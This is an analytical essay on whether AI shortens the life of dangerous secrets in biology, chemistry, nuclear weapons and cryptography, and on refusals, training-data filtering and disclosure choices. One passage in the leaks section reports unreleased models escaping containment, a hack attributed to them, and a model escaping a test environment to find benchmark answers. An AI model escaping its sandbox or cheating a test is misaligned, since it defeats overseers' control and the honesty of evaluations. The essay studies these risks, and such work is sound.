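The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A higher share of people with AI also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for beginners using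 mid-2025 models.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the tacit knowledge argument, because a video can show how to do something that is hard to explain in writing.

But the models' advice was also often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. The task began with choosing the pieces and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right pieces. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the work by hand.

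The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was as high as 41%, not 21%. If all 60 people who started the task had chosen correctly and done the laboratory work as well as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded. That figure is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, it suggests that bad advice caused a good part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

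AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Beginners with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so the beginners were not using the models' full capabilities.

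Neither study measures what AI could do for a trained scientist. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts already have laboratory skills and can recognise a bad answer, so AI could help them in ways that a trial with beginners would miss. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials.

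### Laboratories run by AI

If robots can do the experiments, the person who wants the result may not need any practical skills. The most advanced example so far is AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. A user asks in ordinary language for an experiment, and AI agents search the literature, choose the reagents, plan the work, write code for the instruments, analyse the results and improve the next attempt.

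EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports that AutoDNA made DNA with yields comparable to those experts had achieved by refining the process themselves. In another demonstration, it stored digital information in DNA and read it back without errors. This took 11,382 hardware operations, according to 江's *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (2026).

Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner adds that the demonstrations don't show that a beginner could use the system for dangerous work.

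Robots are less reliable on procedures they haven't done before. *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed laboratory robot that learns missing skills, partly from human teachers. It completed a 20-step task in 66% of 50 runs and a 31-step task in 58%. This means each step succeeded about 98% of the time, counting mistakes the robot corrected itself as successes. At that rate, a 100-step procedure would succeed about one time in seven.

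Many automated laboratories can also do only a narrow range of work. The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a laboratory can connect its instruments well but do few things with them, or have dexterous robots that are hard for an agent to control. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), researchers still set the goals and supplied physical facts that the system could not observe. Robots can also need people to fix them, as the title of an article by Sisson (2026) indicates, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

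So automated laboratories still depend on practical skill, but it comes from the engineers and biologists who build them, and users benefit without having it themselves. As long as there are few such laboratories, their operators are well placed to stop misuse. AutoDNA simulates each program before running it to catch errors such as measuring before the sample is in the instrument, but the simulation doesn't check whether the experiment is dangerous. In a commentary published with the paper, James Zou called for laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agreed that it would need explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments.

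Screening works less well for withheld results. Screeners can recognise a known danger, but they may approve experiments that lead to a secret one because nobody has told them what to look for. Whoever holds the secret must either warn the screeners, which increases the risk of a leak, or accept that they may miss the danger.

### Proposing a chemical and making it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, publicly lists the best-known agents. Secrecy could still matter if somebody found a new agent and did not disclose it. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that when they set a drug-discovery model to favour toxicity, it proposed known chemical weapons that were absent from its training data.

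A holder who withholds a new agent's identity shouldn't expect it to stay secret for long if models can search for molecules like it. But a seeker with a list of candidates is still far from having a weapon. The seeker has to find a way to make the molecule, get ingredients whose sale governments may control, and produce it without being poisoned. The molecule may also not do what the model predicted, which only testing can show.

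The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s. It had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built plant. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people even though the nerve agent was impure, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. The nerve agent was decades old, so Aum didn't have to discover it. This suggests that production was harder than discovery, and that lack of skill was a greater obstacle in biology than in chemistry, though one group's experience can't establish either.

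### Information that is secret from birth

Most information is secret only if a government decides to make it so, but American law treats information about nuclear weapons differently. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. This includes data produced outside the government, so if a private citizen works out a weapon design from library books, it is secret from the moment it exists. People call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Dobson and his colleagues were not allowed to see any secrets, but they needed security clearances because their own ideas would be secret under the law.

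The doctrine reached court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding dead ends.

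He gained about six months. In September a local newspaper published a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had followed the case and put together much of the same information. The government dropped its suit, and *The Progressive* published the article. The lawsuit had revealed that Morland was roughly right and made more people want to look for the secret. Because the suit was dropped, the appeals court never decided whether the Constitution allows the government to claim ownership of a secret that a citizen worked out independently.

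AI models make the doctrine harder to apply. The definition covers information no matter who or what produces it, so a chatbot's correct answer about weapon design could be Restricted Data as soon as it appears on someone's screen. The user and the company that made the model probably couldn't tell, because recognising a correct answer takes knowledge that is itself secret. If either asked the government, officials would give away the secret by confirming that the answer was right, and even an order to delete it would be a strong hint.

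It is also unclear whom the government could hold responsible. The Act's penalties for passing on Restricted Data depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe, but a model is not a person, and its user may have asked an innocent question. If a model can produce a secret that nobody put into it, lawyers could argue over whether the file containing the model is itself Restricted Data. The courts never settled the much simpler question of whether a journalist could publish such a secret.

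Even a clear legal answer would have limited effect. People who give the same question to the same model may get nearly the same answer, as the two teams working on unclonable encryption found. Classifying one user's answer doesn't stop the next user from getting it, and American law can't recall an open-weight model from computers abroad. Preventing the model from giving the answer is more practical. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Officials who know the secrets can help test a filter like this without telling the company everything they know, but the filter works only on models whose owners choose to use it.

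### How much depends on the idea?

If AI rediscovers how to design a basic nuclear weapon, little changes. Three beginners in Livermore's experiment had worked out most or all of a design by 1967, and a country without plutonium or enriched uranium still can't build a weapon. Secrets about how to produce these materials matter more, and some have already leaked. Pakistan's enrichment programme relied on centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. An AI system that found a much cheaper way to enrich uranium would do more harm than one that rediscovered a weapon design, although someone would still have to build the enrichment plant.

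The records of past nuclear tests should stay secret the longest. Kosmos could reproduce researchers' conclusions because it had their data. Nobody outside the nuclear states has the measurements from those thousands of explosions, and an AI system can't work out everything they show by reasoning alone. A leak could reveal the records, but rediscovering what they show would take new tests, which other countries would notice.

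In chemistry, AI could quickly find some withheld ideas, but the main chemical weapons agents are already public. Those keeping a secret have the most to lose if they have discovered a new compound that is easy to make from ordinary ingredients, because controls on materials give little protection once someone else has the idea. If a compound is hard to make, the need for skill and equipment will still delay a rival after the secret is out.

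Withholding ideas matters most in biology, because the materials and equipment are more widely available than in the nuclear case and hundreds of thousands of people have basic laboratory training. A beginner who learns a secret method may still fail in the lab, as nearly everyone did in Active Site's trial. For a trained team, the method may be the main thing missing. How long it helps to withhold a biological result therefore depends on who is looking for it, and experts are both the most likely to find it and the best able to use it.

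Some of the ideas biologists withhold are software. Developers of AI tools that predict protein structures or design new molecules sometimes publish a paper but keep back part of the method, data or program, to limit misuse or protect their business. Others can rebuild such a tool without laboratory experiments. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AISI, describes ReproBAIT, a test of whether coding agents can do this from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at it, which would make releasing only part of a tool less protective. These tools have about as little physical protection as AI laboratories' own methods, though anyone who rebuilds one must still make and test what it designs.

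## Could AI make some secrets last longer?

The people keeping a secret may have better AI than the people seeking it, in which case AI might not make the secret come out sooner. AI companies hold models that nobody else can use, publish less about their methods than they used to, and train their public models to refuse to answer some dangerous questions. Automated research may also need fewer people, so fewer could give the secret away.

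### Models kept for internal use

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models. Some people want to reserve future models for internal use. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Neither company committed in its reply to restricting models to internal use.

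Such a policy would protect results that only the strongest models can find. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. If Anthropic had withheld the proof and public models could not find it, most outsiders would have had to wait for a better model.

Some major results don't need an unreleased model, though. In *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, Hammersley (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5, a public model, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

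Internal models also protect only the secrets of the companies that have them. If a government or a university wants to keep something from an AI company, the company can use its internal model to help uncover it, and the model is very good at this. Anthropic can't rely on its internal models to keep a result from OpenAI either, as the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP showed.

How long the advantage lasts depends partly on price. Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold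 two years later.

OpenAI spent millions of dollars on its Navier–Stokes proof. If it spent $3 million, and the price of that performance fell 13-fold a year, someone else could repeat the work for about $230,000 after one year and $18,000 after two. The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At 3-fold, repeating the work would still cost about $330,000 after two years.

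These figures probably understate how long outsiders would wait for the capabilities of an internal model. The price of a capability can start to fall only once somebody sells it, and if its developer never does, outsiders have to wait for another developer to match it. Research also costs more than producing answers. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and expected the cost of all that to fall much more slowly.

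Other developers have usually caught up quickly. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best public models, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open-weight models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail by a year or less. If companies' internal models were six months ahead of public ones, someone with a good home computer could run a model up to 18 months behind the internal ones.

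But followers may have kept up partly by training on the answers of released models, which they can't do with a model that only its developer can use. Past delays may therefore be a poor guide if the best models stay private. Keeping those models internal would probably add a year or two to the life of a secret that needs one, and perhaps more if followers depend heavily on copying.

### Less to read

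Research agents build on published research, and AI companies have been publishing less. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that leading companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Google had published the design behind modern language models in 2017 but shared little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic published its safety research but held back findings about capabilities. Meta was the exception, with public research and partly open models.

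Newer measurements suggest that companies have become more secretive since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition used some new criteria and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic rose from fourth or fifth place in 2023 into the top two.

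Developers of open models are also disclosing less. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data made up over 79% of downloads in 2022 but 39% by 2025. For instance, the Chinese company Moonshot published two changes to the architecture of its Kimi K3 model but not its training data and methods, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

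John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues studied 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion and found that more than half had never led a scientific paper, as 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work, and it doesn't show whether start-ups used to publish more.

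Academics have become more open, however. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds this trend in papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Agents can also still read everything that companies published before they became secretive.

A secret can take longer to work out when a relevant paper is missing. André Schrottenloher worked out Google's hidden quantum circuit with the help of a method that Google had published, and the AI co-scientist's answer about bacteria drew on a 2023 paper. Without those papers, each would have had more steps to work out. Suppose a secret used to be one step beyond the published literature and each step takes a year. If companies stop publishing and the secret is now three steps away, finding it takes three years. But if AI makes each step five times as fast, three steps take about seven months. In this example, publishing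 less would make the secret last at least as long as it used to only if it ended up at least five steps away.

Less publication can also cause some extra rediscovery, as the patent study by Lück and colleagues found. If every company hides its methods, every rival has a reason to look for them. This would waste a lot of effort, but some searches would succeed.

### Questions that public models turn away

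Public models refuse some hazardous requests, and some companies pass flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with certain questions about AI engineering. A refusal slows down someone seeking a secret only if the developer recognises the danger and no other capable model will help.

A seeker refused by the best AI models might turn to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. When British and American government institutes tested it, its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But it was less capable than the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Refusals by the best models can therefore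 leave a seeker with a much less capable model, at least until open-weight models improve.

Dangerous questions are harder to recognise when the result is secret. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about known weapons, but a question that leads to an unknown weakness in a cipher may look like ordinary mathematics. Refusing all such questions would also stop people who are trying to make ciphers safer.

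### Removing the material from training

Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them or monitor how people use them.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it made by training Kimi K3 much further. The company noticed that this ability rose during the training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It told reporters that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

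Moonshot measured the effect by having two versions of the model try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in programs. For each flaw, the model got the program's code, a short hint, and three attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

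But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%. The extra training raised the score by 57 points with the security material and by almost 48 points without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from something other than that material, probably general programming skill. A seeker could also use a different model, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test.

So a model can become much better at something hazardous without special training in it, if the hazardous skill is mostly an application of a harmless one. This is weaker evidence that a model can discover what nobody taught it. Kimi K3 had probably already been trained on a lot of text about computer security, and Moonshot's filter may have missed some material. The hints also meant that the models were exploiting known flaws, which is easier than finding new ones.

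O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch after removing documents that contained several terms associated with biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as badly as guessing when they had to supply the missing facts without a list of possible answers, but their general knowledge did not suffer. They also continued to lack this knowledge through far more retraining on the subject than models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training. However, they could use a missing fact when the researchers gave them a passage containing it.

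That limitation matters less for a withheld result than for a published one, because nobody outside the holder's circle has a passage to show a model. The model would have to work out the result from what it already knows. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show whether a model could do this, because its questions tested recall and its models, with about one four-hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3, were far too weak to do research.

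### Filling in the gaps

Filtering training data may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Their largest model learned only as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, a bigger loss than in the smaller models.

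Developers can also train a model to be worse at a particular subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that made a model worse at predicting medical text. The model then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have after filtering alone.

However, larger models are also better at filling in gaps. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model worked out that the city was Paris, although no single document said so. Models succeeded on a range of such puzzles but were unreliable, especially the smaller ones. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of fictional chatbots and could then infer which of them had written certain replies, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not.

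A model can learn even from scraps of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from a few French phrases in English documents.

A model can work out that a city is Paris much more easily than it can invent a biological method, because it already knows where Paris is. None of these studies asked a filtered model to do research, so they can't show whether models' ability to infer missing information will improve faster than filtering does. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in only a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering should protect a result that depends on particular biological measurements better than one that follows from general skill in programming or mathematics.

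### Fewer people to talk, more to steal

If AI agents do the work of a large team, the holder of a secret needs to tell fewer people. Suppose that a hundred people know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is about 10%. If twenty people and their agents can do the same work, the chance falls to about 2%.

AI companies are nowhere near that small, and their employees still talk. More than two dozen people spoke to Mills about unreleased models, although she published no technical details of how those models work. Automation also doesn't reduce the number of outsiders that the holder of a secret has to consult or warn. Rumours about Anthropic's lattice result spread after the company had shared drafts with reviewers and the government.

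A small team may also lose more in a single break-in. Human researchers keep much of what they know in their heads, so a thief who steals their report may still lack the practical details. AI agents leave detailed records of what they tried, what failed and how they fixed it, and a thief who copies those records may get most of what he needs. If he also steals the model, he can use it to look for other secrets. In the example above, an 8-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of theft would cancel the benefit of the smaller team.

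The agents themselves may cause leaks. Mills reports that the companies' unreleased models have been difficult to contain in tests, and that such models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. An agent that escapes to cheat on a test could also expose confidential work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

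### When would holders gain more than seekers?

The earlier formula shows how far leaks must fall to offset a more productive outside search. Suppose seekers find a secret at a combined rate of 10% a year and it leaks at another 10%, so that it lasts five years on average. If a smaller team cuts leaks to 2%, the secret lasts longer than before as long as AI makes the outside search less than 1.8 times as productive. If the secret had instead leaked at 100% a year, and leaks fell by the same four-fifths, to 20%, the outside search could become up to nine times as productive without shortening the secret's life.

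So far, many scientists seem to gain less than that. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week and spent most of that time on more research. In a 40-hour week, that is a gain of about a fifth. If outside seekers gained only that much and leaks fell to 2%, the first secret would last about seven years instead of five.

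But most of those scientists were probably using AI as an assistant. The two teams that solved the unclonable encryption problem gave agents most of the work and had proofs within weeks. If outside search becomes ten times as productive, the first secret lasts only about a year, even with leaks at 2%.

AI is therefore most likely to help holders more than seekers when seekers can't get a model or data they need, and when holders protect their computers as carefully as they limit their staff. Refusals and filtering help only if the developers of every capable model use them, including those who release open weights. A training method that an internal model found through very large experiments, or a biological result that depends on unpublished measurements, might meet enough of these conditions to stay secret longer than it would have before AI. A flaw in public software probably would not,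 because anyone can download the code and ordinary programming skill helps a lot in finding the flaw.

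## When is it still worth withholding a result?

Withholding a dangerous result protects people best when the secret outlasts the defence time. By the earlier formula, the chance that it does is exp(−λD), where λ is the total yearly rate of loss and D is the defence time in years.

| Rate of loss per year | Defence takes two weeks | Six months | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 90% | 45% |
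| 1.1 | 96% | 58% | 1% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | almost 0% |

In the earlier example, the well-guarded secret had a rate of 0.2 before AI and 1.1 after. At a rate of 4, a secret lasts three months on average.

A short delay can help a lot if defenders act immediately. Even at the highest of these rates, a secret has an 86% chance of lasting two weeks, which may be long enough for a software company to write a patch and send it to most users.

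Even a long delay achieves much less if no defence exists. If a secret lasts ten years and nobody develops a defence in that time, the delay spares people ten years of harm but leaves them as exposed as they were at the start. Secrecy also makes a defence less likely, because few people will work on a danger they haven't heard of. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recount that some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others thought it had been useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on smallpox drugs.

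Most defences do some good before they are complete. If defenders replace vulnerable systems at a steady pace, the average share they will have replaced when the secret gets out is

(1 − exp(−λD))/(λD)

If the defence takes six months and the rate is 4 a year, defenders have only a 14% chance of replacing every system before the secret gets out, but on average they will have replaced 43% of them by then. They can do better still by starting with the most important ones.

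The defence time for a single secret can also vary greatly between defenders. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies intend to replace their own vulnerable encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and to finish critical systems first. The American and British cybersecurity authorities are aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

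Nobody outside the companies can estimate how fast others will find these weaknesses. If the rate were 1.1 discoveries a year, the secret would have a 54% chance of lasting until the end of June 2027 and about a 1% chance of lasting until 2031. At that rate, secrecy could greatly help an organisation that moves as fast as the two companies, but it would do very little for one that waits for the official date.

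New encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries of the United States are collecting encrypted information now to decipher it later. For those messages, the only protection left is to keep any method of breaking their encryption secret, which remains useful as long as the contents matter.

### "It will be found anyway"

Even if someone else will find the result anyway, as people who favour publication often argue, that person may not find it soon, may not be someone the holder fears, or may not be able to use it.

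Suppose a holder is sure that somebody will eventually find a result, and sees a 60% chance of this happening within the defence time. The holder also sees a one in three chance that the finder is dangerous, and a one in two chance that a dangerous finder could get the result working in time. The chance of harm before the defence is ready is then 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 10%. If AI raised the three figures to 90%, one in two and three in four, the chance would be about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument can become much stronger without becoming decisive.

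AI has most clearly changed how soon people find things, at least when what they need is already public. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that was partway through standardization. The attack roughly halves the scheme's bits of security, so a forgery that should take 2^128 operations, for example, would take about 2^64. Green (2026) notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics, which he thinks makes such problems especially suitable for AI. If Anthropic had withheld the attack, another company's model could probably have found it.

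Whether to withhold a result depends as much on who else would find it as on when. Lewis and colleagues argue that holders can share an easily found result widely if they fear only a few highly skilled adversaries, who probably know it already or will soon work it out. Sharing then helps defenders more than attackers. If holders fear a large number of unskilled people, publishing even an easily found result can be risky, because many of them could never have found it alone.

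A good AI model could move people from the unskilled group to the skilled one, which would weaken this reason for secrecy. So far that is more plausible for software than for laboratory work, where beginners with AI did little better than those without. A person also has to think of asking the model, and an adversary with many ways to do harm may not know which to pursue. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing attention to a dangerous idea, even one that is already public. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which started a biological weapons programme after noticing how much the United States worried about bioterrorism.

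Even if someone dangerous finds a result, it may not be usable. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as a detailed blueprint, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for someone who can work out the details. The gap between the two depends on the field. In cryptography, Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, sees a big difference between a result that cryptographers would publish and one that breaks real traffic. The lattice algorithm was the first kind. It also became less impractical within weeks, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. Drake said that the estimated number of operations fell from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1,000 before publication. That is still far too many to carry out, but the holder of an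 unusable result can't assume it will stay unusable.

People also use the "found anyway" argument to defend doing research, which is a separate question from whether to publish it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They use this view to justify looking for weaknesses, but they keep their own methods secret. These choices are consistent if the companies expect defenders to have time to act before adversaries make the same discoveries.

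### Publish promptly

Aaronson wrote on 30 November that he didn't understand why Anthropic had not released its lattice paper once rumours began to circulate. He said the result posed no imminent threat and that, as a quantum computing theorist, he wanted to see how the algorithm worked. Drake's account partly supports him. Anthropic first planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November, then moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then to Monday. The rumours spread during those extra days, when people had heard of a danger but couldn't judge how serious it was.

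A more general reason to publish is that outside researchers can then check the danger and work on defences against it. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment, but this also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to discover that the main reason for withholding it was wrong.

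Prompt publication works less well when defenders need years to act. Anyone could respond to the HAWK attack immediately by not adopting HAWK, which nobody was using yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stresses that neither this attack nor a second one, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, affected any production system. The December weaknesses are in encryption that people already use, and full publication would give attackers the method long before most organisations could replace that encryption. Aaronson's argument about the lattice paper doesn't apply here, because it depends on there being no imminent threat.

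### Withhold even hints

A dangerous result often works only in combination with others. Lewis and colleagues compare such results to pieces of a puzzle. Each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. If AI can supply missing pieces, every published piece becomes more hazardous, including some that looked harmless when they came out. Google's multiplication method was such a piece, although a person, not an AI system, saw how to use it.

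Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards this position. They are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries as well as the methods. A date could help outsiders guess which model made a discovery, and therefore how good a model they would need to repeat it.

But AI can also make a hint worth less. Suppose there are 100 plausible ways to attack a cipher and one of them works. If each takes a human team a year to explore, a hint that identifies the right one saves about 50 years of work on average, and without it people might not even start. If an AI agent can explore each for $1,000, the hint saves about $50,000, a small sum for a government. Hints therefore matter most when each attempt is still expensive, as it was for the agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, or when people don't yet know there is anything to look for.

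Bostrom points out that hiding hints can also attract attention, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, it became a bestseller. Lewis and colleagues think that trying to make information secret late is especially likely to backfire, because people can learn from a public argument over a paper which part of it is dangerous. Someone who wants to withhold hints therefore has to decide before giving talks or circulating drafts.

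Researchers can avoid having to keep a result secret by not looking for it, and Bostrom suggests that society could invest less in discovering certain kinds of information. He also warns that a country far ahead of its rivals may gain little by racing further ahead, since secrets might leak faster as the gap widens. Not looking works better for a new weapon, which can't leak if nobody invents it, than for a cipher, whose weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them.

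### Control what else an attacker needs

A holder who assumes that the idea will get out can still try to control the other things an attacker needs, such as materials, unpublished data or a capable AI model. Livermore's experiment supports this approach for nuclear materials, and Kosmos's results support it for unpublished data.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures protect against attacks on weaknesses that nobody has found yet, which withholding a particular result can't do.

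Lewis and colleagues give a good reason not to rely only on controlling materials. They argue that information is increasingly the greatest security concern in biology, but that existing policy still focuses on physical materials. Information can also replace other resources, so if someone discovers an easier way to do something dangerous, controls on the equipment for the harder way become much less useful.

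Controls on models have gaps too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and their safeguards don't bind the developers of open-weight models. If the companies give trusted cryptographers a way around the safeguards, those cryptographers could also leak something.

### Sharing part of a result

Someone who holds a result can share it with some people and not others. Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing it in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones.

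Sharing a result with defenders first lets them start work while it is still secret, but each person told might leak it. If 40 people know a secret and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given week, the chance that it gets out within two weeks is 55%. With 10 people, the chance is 18%. Drake thought that the group reviewing Anthropic's lattice results was too large, and blamed inadvertent leaks and the use of Slack instead of an encrypted messaging service. He still considered the review a net benefit, and its organisers want to set up a permanent successor.

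Telling a government first has a similar drawback. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from a RAND research centre, mentions an expert's warning that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even if officials promise to share it only with those who need to know. A company that reports a weakness in encryption also has to consider that some agencies would like to exploit the weakness.

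A warning can sometimes be useful without the sensitive details. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that rival companies or countries may benefit from telling one another when a new AI system could help criminals around the world. It adds that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system may be too sensitive to share.

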